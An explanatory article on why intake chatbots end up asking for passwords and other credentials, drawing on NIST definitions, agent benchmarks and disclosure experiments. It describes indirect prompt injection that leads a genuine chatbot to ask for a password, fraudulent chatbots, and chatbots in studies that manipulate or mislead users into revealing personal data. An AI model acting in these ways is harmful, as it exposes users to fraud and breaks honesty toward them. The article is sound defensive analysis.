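# How chatbots that gather information come to ask for passwords and other credentials

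## Conversational intake, credentials and phishing

In conversational intake, a chatbot asks a user for the information it needs before it acts. For example, a phone company's chatbot asks for an account number before it opens a support case, and a bank's chatbot asks for a date of birth before it discusses a balance. These conversations replace web forms, and most of the questions are routine. The risk begins when the chatbot asks for a password, a one-time code or a passport scan, because anyone who has these may be able to impersonate the user.

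The practice is older than today's language models. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes "slot-filling" dialogues, in which a system needs a value for every required field, or slot, on a preset list before it can complete a task. For a cinema ticket, the slots include the film, the theatre, the date and the number of seats.

Newer systems have more freedom in what they ask. *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery* (Gui, Zandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of psychiatric intake built on 655 clinician-written questions. It compares random questioning and a standard clinical form with a language model that adapted its choice of questions during the interview. The question bank limited what that model could ask, but a general support chatbot usually has no such bank and composes its own questions.

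### How a chatbot moves an engineer's visit

Suppose a broadband customer opens a support chat and asks to move Thursday's engineer visit to the following week. The company that deploys the chatbot and writes its instructions is the operator. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can't access the company's diary on its own, so the operator connects it to tools, which are external functions it can call to do things such as look up a customer, list free appointments or change a booking. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description that includes its required fields. The operator also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent to the model with every conversation and normally hidden from the customer.

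At each turn, the operator's software passes the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. The model returns either a message for the customer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and the values to run it on. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and passes everything back to the model. In the broadband case, the chatbot asks for a phone number, and a lookup tool returns the customer's record, which includes Thursday's visit. Another tool returns the free appointments. The customer picks one, the chatbot repeats the change and waits for the customer to confirm, and a last tool call moves the booking.

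Published instructions for test agents follow much the same pattern. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which language-model agents serve simulated customers, the retail agent must list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. In *C³-Bench* (2025), the agent must ask the user whenever a tool's required field is empty. Nothing in this basic arrangement separates harmless fields from dangerous ones, since a phone number and a password are both text that a tool may need.

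### Identifiers, identity data and credentials

An identifier shows which account or person the customer means, such as an email address, an account number or a case reference. It should not grant access by itself. Identity data are facts or documents that a company uses to check who someone is, such as a date of birth, a social security number or an image of a passport. A credential is a secret that proves who someone is or grants access. Passwords, PINs, one-time codes, API keys and session tokens (the strings that keep a browser signed in) are credentials.

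The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes these distinctions more precisely in its digital identity guidelines. NIST released the fourth revision in July 2025, after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments. The guidelines are primarily for US federal services, but private companies may adopt them.

NIST's *Glossary* defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to one entity in a given context and never to another. A name is not an identifier by this definition, because two customers can share it. Names, addresses and dates of birth are attributes, and a driver's licence is identity evidence; "identity data" covers both. Asking for such data can be proper. The identity-proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) requires a provider to check a government identifier, such as a Social Security or passport number, among other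 facts before it enrols someone.

NIST calls a password an authenticator, meaning something a person possesses and controls and uses to prove identity. The main volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) specifies that authenticators "always contain or comprise a secret", and it rejects methods that do not. NIST defines a "credential" as the record that binds a person's identity to an authenticator. But NIST also uses the word in its everyday sense. Its answers to common questions about the previous revision (NIST, 2022) describe phishing as an attempt to fool someone "into providing valid credentials". "Credential" has that everyday meaning from here on.

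Chatbot instructions are much looser about what counts as proof. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) contains instructions for a bank's agent, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) contains instructions for a telecom company's agent. Together with the instructions in *τ²-Bench*, these include five versions of the check.

| Instructions | What the agent accepts before it opens or changes a record |
|---|---|
| *τ²-Bench*, retail | Email address, or name with zip code |
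| *τ²-Bench*, airline | User ID |
| *τ²-Bench*, telecom | Phone number, customer ID, or full name with date of birth |
| *τ-Emotion-Bench*, telecom | Email address or phone number |
| *τ-Knowledge*, bank | Any two of date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address |

Nothing in the right-hand column is a secret as NIST defines the term. The bank's instructions come closest to a real check because they specify that a full name or user ID is not enough. Under the retail instructions, the agent must "authenticate" the customer by locating a user ID, which is only a lookup. Researchers wrote all five sets of instructions for tests, so they are weak evidence of what real banks and shops do.

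Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, showed how a lookup of this kind can fail. They added to a retail benchmark a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup returned that second customer first, agents built on models older than the latest Claude and GPT releases changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The test included no impostors, but one who knew a neighbour's name and zip code would pass the same check. As a fix, Zhao and colleagues tried asking for the customer's street as well and returning an account only on a match. Honest customers who knew their street then completed their tasks about as often as when there was only one customer with that name. Street addresses aren't secret either, so the fix prevents mix-ups but does little to stop impostors.

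Customers sometimes notice when an agent asks them to prove their right to an account as well as identify it. In a sample dialogue from *IHBench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, a caller gives a case number and objects when the agent also asks for a full legal name and date of birth. The caller thinks the case number should be enough. It is enough to find the case, but it doesn't show who is calling. The date of birth helps a little, although relatives, employers and anyone with an old stolen database may have it too.

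### Where the line is hard to draw

A practical test is to ask what a stranger could do with only this item. The answer depends as much on the system that receives the item as on the item itself.

An account number is normally an identifier. *τ-Emotion-Bench* lists it as an ordinary part of a billing account, along with the balance and the next billing date, and companies print it on bills. But if the broadband company lets anyone who gives the number redirect an engineer or order a replacement SIM card, the company is using it as a password. It is a poor password because anyone who finds a discarded bill can read it, and the customer cannot easily change it.

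The last four digits of a payment card change roles in the same way. The telecom records in *τ²-Bench* include them in the description of a payment method to help distinguish one card from another, and shops print them on receipts for the same reason. If a helpline accepts those digits as proof of identity, they need to be kept secret, but shops still have no reason to stop printing them.

Earlier editions of NIST's guidelines accepted answers to security questions, such as a mother's maiden name, as a form of authenticator. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that they were withdrawn because such questions often rest on information that is "private but not secret" and because people give the same answers to several sites. NIST's 2022 answers add that attackers can discover many of the responses and that some questions have few possible ones. The 2025 revision bars security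 questions both for signing in and for verifying identity, though a provider may still use them as an extra check against fraud. A maiden name is therefore identity data, and a company that resets a password based on it is treating it as a credential.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* lists one-time codes among the secrets, but it also states that a code sent only to confirm an email address is not part of authentication. In a chat window, a six-digit code that confirms an address looks the same as one that completes a sign-in, and only the message that came with the code shows which kind it is. A sign-in code works once and soon expires, which limits the damage if it stays in a log for a week but doesn't protect against someone who uses it within a minute.

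An API key is a string that a program sends with its requests so that a service knows whose account is making them. NIST's guidelines do not explicitly cover API keys, because they leave out machines that authenticate to other machines and access to programming interfaces on a person's behalf. Under the stranger test, an API key is a credential, and often a strong one, since many services accept a valid key without further proof. It is also easy to mistake for a setting, and a chatbot that helps a developer connect two programs can ask for the key the same way it asks for a server's name.

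OAuth is a standard that makes many such requests unnecessary. The user signs in directly with the service, which gives another program a token that allows limited access and that the user can revoke. If the broadband customer wants the chatbot to find a free afternoon in an online calendar, the calendar company shows its own sign-in page and issues a token for reading the calendar. The chatbot's operator never receives the password. A thief could still use a stolen token, but it would give less access than the password.

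### Phishing and social engineering

Phishing means getting someone to hand over secrets by posing as a party entitled to them. NIST's glossary defines it more narrowly as using a lure, usually an email, to bring a person to a counterfeit of the service that checks the sign-in, where they give up information that lets the attacker pose as them to the real service. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* describes the attacker as "masquerading as a legitimate verifier". Social engineering is broader, covering any deception that gains a person's trust in order to obtain sensitive information, get unauthorised access or commit fraud. It doesn't require a counterfeit website, since a caller can claim to be from the IT department and talk a clerk into opening a file.

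Both definitions are hard to apply to chatbots. If an honest company's chatbot asks for a password because someone designed the intake badly, nobody has deceived the customer, so the request is not phishing under either definition. The password may still be exposed, and the customer may be more willing to answer the next request, which could come from a thief. If an attacker takes control of a genuine company's chatbot, the website and chatbot are both real, so the counterfeit in NIST's definition is missing. The broader definition still fits, because the attacker is using the company's standing to obtain secrets that only the company, if anyone, had a right to ask for.

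### Four routes to a credential request

A chatbot can come to ask for a credential in four ways, and the broadband customer could meet any of them.

A chatbot may ask for credentials because its operator designed it to. For example, the operator may make the account PIN a required field in the tool that moves appointments, or write in the system prompt that the chatbot must check the PIN before moving one. The chatbot then asks for the PIN every time.

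The model may infer that it needs a credential although nobody told it to ask for one. The system prompt might require the chatbot to verify the customer without specifying how, and the model might decide to ask for the account password. *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?* (2024) gives an example that involves both design and inference. A tool that looks up a bank balance requires a token, the token requires the user's password, and the user has not given one. Whoever built the tools made the password necessary, but a model that traces these requirements back to the password has worked out for itself what to ask for.

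A dishonest operator may copy the look of the broadband company's support chat and write a system prompt designed to collect passwords. The model then carries out the fraud by following its instructions.

An attacker may have taken control of a legitimate chatbot, usually through indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads and follows instructions hidden in an email, web page or document. If the chatbot consults a router advice page where an attacker has added such instructions, its next message may ask the customer to confirm a password, even though nothing the company or the customer wrote called for one.

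Customers may be unable to tell the four cases apart, since even the wording of the question can be the same. The cases differ in who has to act. A company can remove a PIN field from its own tool, write clearer instructions, and test what its model asks for. It cannot correct the system prompt of a fraudster's copy, and its own model may not follow even a well-written system prompt once hostile text has reached it.

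The evidence on these routes comes from accounts of the mechanism, experiments on people, surveys of published apps, security demonstrations, reported cases and tests of defences. Experiments and demonstrations show what can happen under chosen conditions, and surveys describe only the apps they sampled. Reported cases establish that something happened, but not how often.

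## How an intake chatbot comes to ask for a password

An honest chatbot can ask for a password because a tool requires one and the customer has not given it yet. It asks for a travel date or a delivery address for the same reason. For example, the broadband company might build its tool for moving engineer visits to require the customer's password for the online account portal.

### The broadband example with a password field

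The operator describes the tool to the model in a schema like this one:

```json
{
  "name": "move_engineer_visit",
  "description": "Move a customer's engineer visit to a new time.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "visit_id": {"type": "string"},
      "postcode": {"type": "string"},
      "new_time": {"type": "string"},
      "portal_password": {"type": "string"}
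    },
    "required": ["visit_id", "postcode", "new_time", "portal_password"]
  }
}
```

The "properties" are the values the tool accepts, and the "required" list contains the ones it needs to run. Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models, defines the required list in its guide *function calling* as the "arguments the model must supply". A developer could write this schema without thinking about chat, for instance by building the tool on top of the portal's web page, where customers sign in before they change a visit.

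The customer opens the chat and asks to move Thursday's visit to next week. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's programming interface turns the tool definitions and the operator's instructions into a system prompt. "portal_password" is therefore already in a Claude model's prompt before the chatbot asks its first question.

Next the model picks a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* gives a similar account. ChatGPT already worked this way in 2023, when OpenAI opened a store for plugins (add-ons from outside developers). For *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (2024), Yan, Wan and colleagues built a plugin and recorded its traffic. ChatGPT chose a plugin by its description and then took the values for the request, such as a city and a date, from what the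 user had typed.

As before, the chatbot looks up the broadband customer by phone number, which gives it the visit's reference and the postcode, and the customer picks a free appointment, Tuesday at ten. The model now has every required value except the password. No lookup will supply that, because a well-run company does not store passwords in readable form. The customer profile in *τ²-Bench*, which is typical in this respect, includes a date of birth, an email address, a postal address and the last four digits of a payment card, but no password or PIN. A password is therefore among the fields most likely to be left for the customer to fill in when a developer requires them.

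At this point the model can ask for the missing value, make one up or tell the customer that it can't continue. Anthropic reports that its Opus models are much more likely to notice a missing value and ask for it, while its Sonnet models may ask or may infer a reasonable value. For example, Sonnet might fill in New York if a user asks about the weather without naming a place. An invented password would only produce an error, and the model would probably then ask for the real one. So a model that is better at noticing missing values may ask for the password sooner.

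The chatbot writes that it needs the customer's online account password to move the visit. The customer types it, the model copies it into the tool call, and the software moves the visit to Tuesday. Each part has done what its developer built it to do, and nobody has attacked the system.

If the developer deletes "portal_password" from the schema and runs the conversation again, it goes the same way until the customer chooses Tuesday. The chatbot then has every value it needs, so it asks only whether to move the visit to Tuesday at ten. The developer has to delete the field from both "required" and "properties". If it is deleted only from "required", it becomes optional, and the chatbot still receives its name and may ask for it.

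Deleting the field also removes a check, since anyone who knows the phone number can now move the visit. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, includes one replacement for that check. Its agent answers a utility's billing line and asks for the account number, the full name and one further item: the last four digits of a card, the postal code or the amount of the last bill. A verification tool compares the answers with the company's records, reports only whether they match, and locks after three failures. The other tools cannot open the account until verification succeeds, and they then use the verified account even if the model supplies a different account number. A relative with an old bill might still pass, but the customer never has to give a password.

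### Why a schema treats a password like a postcode

In the broadband schema, "postcode" and "portal_password" are both required text strings. A tool definition in Anthropic's *define tools* has a name, a description and a schema that gives each input's type and whether it is required. None of these parts marks a value as secret or specifies that it may come from a lookup but never from a chat. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, has separate rules on what its servers may request from users, but an ordinary schema has no such rules.

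A password field differs from other fields only in its wording. Models are trained on many fraud warnings that contain the word "password", so seeing it in a field name may well make a model less likely to ask for one. A developer can also write a warning into the field's description. But the software that checks the tool call doesn't distinguish password fields from others, and a name like "access_phrase" or "code" is a weaker sign that the field is for a credential.

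*τ-Knowledge*, a benchmark set in a fictional bank, includes a tool for activating a replacement debit card that takes the card's last four digits, expiry date, security code and PIN. In a sample conversation between two copies of GPT-5.2, the one playing the customer types all four values into the chat, and the one playing the agent passes them to the tool, which activates the card. Banks do need some way to activate cards, but the example shows how a chatbot can come to handle secrets, because researchers who set out to imitate ordinary bank support gave it a tool that takes a PIN. Surveys of published tools would be needed to show how often real developers do the same.

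A tool can also require a value in the middle of a conversation. In the street check that Zhao and colleagues tried, the lookup returned an error message that a street address was required, and the agents then asked for one. If an error message listed a password as required, the agents would presumably ask for that too, even if the word "password" appeared nowhere in the schema.

### Instructions to ask for missing values

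Developers often tell models to collect missing information. In *C³-Bench*, the agent must ask whenever a required field is empty. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the customer-service benchmark that *τ²-Bench* extends, has similar instructions. Its airline agent must obtain the user ID, then ask for the trip type, origin and destination, and must collect each passenger's name and date of birth. Some instructions are in the tool descriptions, such as the one for exchanging retail items, which requires the agent to explain the exchange and ask for a yes or no.

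These documented instructions all concern harmless or fairly ordinary values. It is an inference, though a direct one, that they also lead to password requests. An instruction to ask for every missing value covers a password unless someone writes an exception or designs the system so that it doesn't need the password. The airline policy in *τ-bench* removes the need to ask for card numbers in this way. Customers may pay only with methods already in their profile, "for safety reasons", so the agent can refer to a saved card.

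The inference is weaker when no field mentions a password and the model has to work out what a task needs. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, call this the semantic boundary problem. Conventional software collects the data its form lists, but an agent has to decide what data an ordinary-language request requires. "Sort out my broadband account" could require a phone number or full access to the portal.

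### Identity checks

The retail agent in *τ-bench*, like the one in *τ²-Bench*, looks up customers by email address or by name and zip code. It must begin every conversation with this check, even if the customer has already given a user ID. In one sample conversation, the agent, built on GPT-4o, asks for an email address. The simulated customer declines to share one in the chat and offers the name on the order and the zip code it shipped to. The agent finds a user ID matching that name and zip code and says it has authenticated the customer. In another sample, the email address matches no record, so the agent uses name and zip code instead.

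Agents in later benchmarks ask for more. The bank agent in *τ-Knowledge* needs two of four personal details, and the utility's agent in *VAmoS Part Deux* needs three matching items. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), an insurance agent finds the customer's policy, then asks for a date of birth or the answer to a security question about the name of a first pet. The agent treats that answer as proof of identity, although NIST has barred that kind of question for verifying identity.

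These checks only partly explain why a chatbot would ask for a password. They show that identity policies routinely make chatbots ask for personal information before they help, but none of them requires a password, and a policy that lists acceptable items gives the model little reason to add one. The risk is greater when a policy only instructs the agent to verify the customer. *TOD-ProcBench*, an Amazon benchmark (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025), includes several instructions of this kind. In one, when a customer's confirmation email shows the wrong quantity of items, the agent must get a name or account ID and an order ID and then "verify customer's identity", but the instruction doesn't specify how.

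Their instructions for changing a phone number do list acceptable items, and tell the agent to ask for two or three of them: zip code, PIN, username, password, email address and a previous order ID. An agent could follow this instruction exactly by asking for a PIN and a password. A language model wrote the list after it was given a set of support chats and told to write down the policy that the human agents had followed.

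### Imitation of support conversations

The chats came from *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which presents 10,042 conversations between people playing customers and people playing agents of a fictional online shop. The agents were crowdworkers who had passed a 20-question exam on the shop's guidelines, which required them to complete steps in a fixed order. Chen and colleagues stress that an agent must verify a customer's identity before resetting a password. Agents earned $1.50 per conversation and, to encourage clarifying questions, a $1 bonus for correctly identifying what the customer wanted.

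Ghazarian and colleagues grouped these chats into 55 customer purposes, averaging 146 chats each, and had language models write one set of instructions per group. In the chat printed beside the phone-number instructions, the human agent asks for the customer's name and current phone number but not a password. Agents in other chats may have asked for one, or the model may have added it as a typical proof of identity. Either way, a model turned examples of customer service into a rule that agents collect passwords. Human annotators then compared the instructions with the chats, but they were asked only whether the instructions were accurate and whether anything important was missing, so their answers would not flag a request that was accurate but unsafe.

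Rules extracted in this way can go straight into a chatbot. Ghazarian and colleagues see an advantage in plain-language instructions because human agents and chatbots can share them without conversion. *Turning Conversations into Workflows* (2025) presents a framework for extracting the steps of service agents' work from conversations, again using the chats from Chen and colleagues. One extracted workflow merged two rounds of questions into one and dropped the question about the account ID, so extraction can also change what the chatbot asks for.

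A model may also learn to ask for credentials directly, by training on transcripts that contain many such requests. *NatCS* (2023), a collection of customer-support dialogues, includes a banking conversation in which the agent asks a customer who wants a savings balance for a date of birth, an account number, a driver's licence or other state ID number, and a credit card number. It is an inference that commercial chatbots ask for secrets because they learned from such transcripts, and showing it would require comparing models trained with and without them.

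Call centres also have a good reason to ask for facts they already hold. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a scoring rule under which agents may confirm a caller's date of birth, address or insurance number only after they have asked for it and the caller has provided it. The rule keeps an impostor from learning these details from the agent. A chatbot that follows it will ask for information already on the customer's record, and customers become used to such questions.

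### Training that rewards questions

Many researchers consider it a fault when a model acts without asking, and Zhao and colleagues cite several tests of this. *When2Call* scores whether a model calls a tool, asks a follow-up question or declines. In *InteractComp*, search agents rarely asked for clarification even when the query was ambiguous. On *CAR-bench*, leading models consistently succeeded on fewer than 50% of the tasks that called for clarification, because they acted too soon. These results give developers good reason to train models to ask more.

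One way to do that is reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies it to agents that use tools while talking to users, and tests them on *τ-bench* and *τ²-Bench*. Such training could use a reward like the scoring in *τ-bench*, which gives an agent full marks if the database ends up in the correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer wanted. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score full marks and still break a rule, for instance by processing a return without getting the customer's confirmation.

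An unnecessary request for a password would not lower that score either, as long as the agent finished the task. If a developer used this reward to train a model on the broadband tool as first built, a conversation would succeed only if the model obtained the password, so training would make the model more likely to ask for it. Clarification training is documented, but its link to password requests is inferred from the scoring rule, because nobody in these studies trained a model on a tool with a password field.

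### Offers to log in without a tool

Suppose the broadband customer complains that the portal won't accept the new date. A chatbot might offer to sign in and fix it, and ask for the password, even though it has no tool that could open the portal. The customer would then reveal the password without getting the problem fixed. Language models are known for making up offers like this, which would be modelled on what a helpful person with a browser might do.

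This cause is inferred from indirect evidence. The bank's system prompt in *τ-Knowledge* forbids the agent to make up "actions that you can take on behalf of the user" or the names of tools. The retail agent in *τ-bench* must not make up procedures. Researchers probably wrote these rules because they had seen or expected invented abilities, but neither set of rules includes an example of an agent offering to log in. *VAmoS Part Deux* makes a related point about invented facts. Its verification tool never reveals which answer was wrong, but the model can still invent an explanation.

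If such offers happen, operators could easily miss them. A password typed in response to an empty offer leads to no tool call, so a company that reviews only its tool logs, and not the conversations, would find nothing unusual. The instructions in *τ-Knowledge* contain a better response for tasks that customers should do themselves. Where the bank's documents allow it, the agent gives the customer a tool to use in the bank's portal or app. The broadband chatbot could likewise explain where to change the date and let the customer sign in.

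### How far good models and written rules prevent the request

A sceptic could answer that most of this is avoidable, because current models can identify passwords as sensitive, and operators can forbid the question in one line, which prevents it if the model complies. There is some support for this view. In the sample conversations from *τ-bench*, where the policy lists the acceptable details, the agent asks for those and nothing more secret. The voice agent in *IHBench* insists on a date of birth after the caller objects, but it was about to say that it was not asking for a social security number or financial information when the caller interrupted.

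The best numerical evidence concerns caution about irreversible actions rather than password requests. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to do things such as cancel a reservation when the search results gave a count of two matching records but showed only one. Under a system prompt that described only the agent's role, 36 models older than the latest Claude and GPT releases went ahead in 54% of runs. Adding one line that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised cut this to 9%. The latest Claude and GPT models always looked up the other record and never went ahead, even without the added line. Better training and a short written rule can therefore each change behaviour a great deal. It is reasonable to expect the same for password requests, but the experiment did not test them.

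The added line also made most of the older models less willing to act when only one record existed and acting was correct. A broad ban on sensitive questions could similarly stop a chatbot from asking for a postcode it needs. *τ-Knowledge* uses a narrower rule, under which the agent must not ask for documents or receipts unless the bank's knowledge base clearly explains how to process them. A company could write the same kind of rule for credentials.

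However, models do not follow every rule. The insurance agent in *One Success Isn't Reliability* verified its customer and then granted a payment extension that violated a policy constraint it had just seen. In *τ-Knowledge*, the best agent completed about a quarter of its tasks on a single attempt, and no agent completed more than 13.4% of them in all four attempts. Newer models have since replaced those agents, and the tasks test much besides rule-following, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would break a ban on asking for passwords.

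Benchmarks like *τ-bench* have limits. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, lists tasks in the original that no agent can solve and a way of combining scores that makes some models look better than they are. Language models also play the customers, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins for people. A simulated customer follows a script and has no real password to protect. To measure how often models ask for passwords, researchers would have to give them a vague instruction to verify the customer, offer them no password field, and count the requests.

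A written rule also cannot fix the broadband schema. If the system prompt forbids asking for passwords but the tool still requires one, a model that obeys the rule cannot move the engineer's visit from Thursday. It can only apologise or transfer the customer to a person.

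## Why people answer: how the request looks routine, and experiments on disclosure

A chatbot's request for a password does no harm until someone supplies the password. When the broadband chatbot asks for the portal password, the customer can refuse, close the window or phone the company. But several features of the conversation make typing the password the easiest option, and they work the same way whether or not the chatbot is legitimate. Researchers have run experiments on what people will tell chatbots and automated callers. Most of the experiments used personal facts or invented secrets, because it would be hard to justify collecting strangers' real passwords.

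### Questions that customers expect

Support desks usually won't help until the customer has passed an identity check. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on simulated phone calls, includes callers who try to get around the check. The agents handled all 33 calls correctly in a scenario about a branch-manager bypass, and 29 of 33 in one where the caller claimed to have already passed verification. A bank would want its agents to be this firm, but customers learn from it that they have to answer the questions to get help.

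The same agents were worse at withholding information, passing only 11 of the 33 calls in which callers probed for a name or address. A fraudster who collects such details from a company's helpline could later quote them to the customer, which would make a caller or chatbot sound like the company.

Many customers have also given actual secrets to legitimate companies. Before banks commonly offered OAuth connections, budgeting apps asked for the customer's online banking username and password, signed in as the customer and copied the transactions. Some payment apps also signed in this way to confirm that the person adding a bank account owned it. These apps generally did what they promised. Some phone agents text customers a one-time code and ask them to read it back, even though the message may warn against sharing the code with anyone. A customer used to such requests has no obvious reason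 to find the broadband chatbot's question strange.

### Small questions before the large one

By the time the broadband chatbot asks for the password, the customer has answered everything else, and refusing would mean giving up the appointment or starting again by phone. In a related effect that psychologists call "foot in the door", people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The honest system asks for the password last by accident, but a fraudster can do so deliberately.

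Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, give an example from an experiment with chatbots designed to extract information. A student asks for help managing time before final exams. The chatbot recommends a study technique and asks what the main distractions are, and the student names an online game. The chatbot then offers to set up personalised reminders and asks for a phone number to do so. The student provides one, but the reminder service does not exist.

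Romance scammers spend much longer on the early steps. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 36 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, not knowing that one was a language model. Both partners followed a seven-day plan for building trust through emotional support and regular contact, based on scam playbooks and victims' chats. A support chat can skip most of this because the customer arrives wanting something and usually trusts the company whose name is on the page.

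### What a login page has and a chat box lacks

On the portal's login page, the code marks one box as a password field, so the browser shows dots instead of the characters. The address bar shows the site's domain, which the customer can compare with the company's real one. A password manager makes that comparison automatically, because it stores each password with its domain and offers to fill it in only there. If a link leads to a lookalike address with one letter changed, the manager offers nothing, which may alert even a customer who never looked at the address.

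A chat box is an ordinary text field. The browser can't detect that a message will contain a password, so it shows every character. The password manager doesn't offer to fill in a password either, but that is normal in a chat, so users don't take it as a warning. A customer who wants to use a stored password has to copy it from the manager and paste it in, which skips the manager's check that the site's domain matches the saved one. The password then stays visible in the conversation, and a copy may remain in the operator's logs.

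Some phishing sites have their own chatbots, but checking the address bar can still reveal that a support page is a fraudster's copy. Checking doesn't help when the real company's chatbot asks for the password, because the address shows only who runs the page, not whether the company meant the chatbot to ask. In a messaging app or on the phone, the customer may have no web address to check.

Login pages are far from safe, because many people ignore the address bar and a fake page can hide the typed characters just as well as a real one. The password manager's check is the most useful of the three safeguards because it doesn't depend on the user paying attention, but a chat doesn't have it.

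### A randomised trial with personal facts

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how much a system prompt alone can change what people reveal. They built twelve chatbots by combining four system prompts with three models that anyone can download: a small and a large version of Llama 3, and the small Mistral 7B. They recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and collected 502 usable conversations. Each participant talked to one randomly chosen chatbot about any topic they liked, believing the study was about their experience of using it.

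The benign chatbot had an ordinary prompt with no instruction to collect anything. The direct chatbot asked openly for personal information throughout the conversation. The "user-benefit" chatbot gave a useful answer before asking. The reciprocal chatbot also answered first, and added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences, and assurances that it would not judge the user and would keep what they said confidential.

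Software counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories. A researcher coded 60 of the conversations by hand to check the software, and the results largely agreed.

| Chatbot | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk | Conversations in which users showed discomfort | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Most (level with user-benefit) | Higher | 33.6% | 16 |
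| User-benefit | Most (level with direct) | Higher | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer, but well above benign | Lower | None reported | 4 |
| Benign | Close to none | Lower | – | 3 |

The last column comes from a check on honesty. Zhan and colleagues sampled 70 people who admitted giving false details and compared their conversations with Prolific's records. They could check 41 of them, and 40 had given false details. Many had already given Prolific the true answers, so they were hiding those answers from the chatbot rather than from the researchers.

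Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective because it obtained much more information than the benign chatbot, yet participants trusted it about as much and rarely lied to it. It did not collect the most, however. A thief who needs accurate details might well prefer it, but one who only wants volume and can sort out the false answers later would do better with the blunter prompts.

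The three data-collecting chatbots asked for personal information about equally often, so they differed mainly in how they asked. One participant told a user-benefit chatbot that they wanted to change jobs because of awkward colleagues and low pay. They expected questions about their skills, but the chatbot asked for their name and age, and they eventually repeated their original request to get the conversation back on track. A user of the direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Users of the reciprocal chatbot described its questions as relevant and the conversation as natural, though a few found its stories about other people's experiences inauthentic. Because the reciprocal chatbot's prompt combined sympathy, stories, reassurance and better-timed questions, the trial can't show which mattered most.

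Relevance is probably the most important of these for support chatbots. The direct and user-benefit chatbots annoyed people by asking for information with no clear connection to the conversation. A support chatbot rarely has that problem. When it asks for a password to move an appointment, the reason is already clear, so it doesn't need sympathy or stories to make the request seem justified.

Zhan and colleagues also compared the chatbots with a form that invited 50 other people to give personal details in exchange for a more personalised chat. Only 12 (24%) gave any, and the three who completed every field all gave false information. With the large Llama model, 97.5% of people who talked to the user-benefit chatbot and 93% of those who talked to the reciprocal one revealed something personal. The comparison favours the chatbots, however, because the form was marked as entirely optional and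 had a button for continuing without it, while a chatbot could ask repeatedly and needed only one answer to count as a success.

The choice of model made some difference. The large Llama model obtained more information than either small one, partly because it often asked several questions at once. Mistral 7B tended to stop asking after the first few exchanges. All three models are old, and a current one would probably follow such a prompt more consistently.

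The trial covered only personal facts. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and were less likely to mention their health or income. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can draw out such facts and that its manner affects how honest people are. It did not measure how often people disclose passwords, which most people guard more carefully than their age. A wary user can also give a false age and carry on chatting, but a false password makes the broadband tool fail, so the customer has to give the real one or go without the appointment.

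### Chatbots that adapt their questions

The chatbots in that trial accepted whatever personal details came up. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could obtain a kind of information its operator had chosen in advance. They recruited 84 people in China, mostly students, with an average age of about 24. Each had nine conversations about study, work and daily life.

Before each reply, the adaptive chatbot estimated how willing the user seemed to share information and how precise the user's answers were. It then chose one of four approaches: lead up to the question from a general topic, state something slightly wrong for the user to correct, mention what other people do, or mislead the user about why it needed the information. Finally, it reworded the message to make it less intrusive. The baseline chatbot also tried to collect information and reworded its messages, but did not use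 the four approaches.

The adaptive chatbot obtained at least one item of the chosen kind in 73.3% of conversations. How much the adapting added is unclear because the paper gives two baseline figures, 20.2% and 32.7%. A version that always led up to its question gradually reached 49.5%, and one that always misled the user reached 63.3%. These figures suggest that gradual escalation helps somewhat by itself, but the groups were tiny. Split evenly across the study's fourteen combinations of approach and aim, there would be six people in each, so one or two talkative participants could noticeably change a result.

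One of the six kinds of information was "authenticating" data. The chatbots obtained some in 43.7% of conversations when they aimed for it, and in none when they had no particular target. The paper doesn't define the category, which could include identity numbers or account names as well as credentials, so the figure can't be read as a success rate for passwords. To protect participants' anonymity, the researchers didn't check whether the answers were true, though participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information. Some of that information may have been secret, but the study can't show how many people would give a chatbot a working password.

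The paper describes only one password request in detail, and the user refused it. The user wanted to organise a team's project files. The chatbot asked which tools the team used, sympathised about the limits of the team's internal system, and then offered to sync the files if the user gave it the login. The user replied that company policy forbade this, and the chatbot dropped the subject and went on helping. The offer was plausible, but because of the policy, the user did not need to work out whether it was honest.

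Most participants did not see the questions as an attack. One believed the chatbot was asking for more information to solve the task better. Another found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. Participants trusted the adaptive version no less than the baseline. People probably answer legitimate intake chatbots mainly because they also believe the questions help with the task, and in those cases they are usually right.

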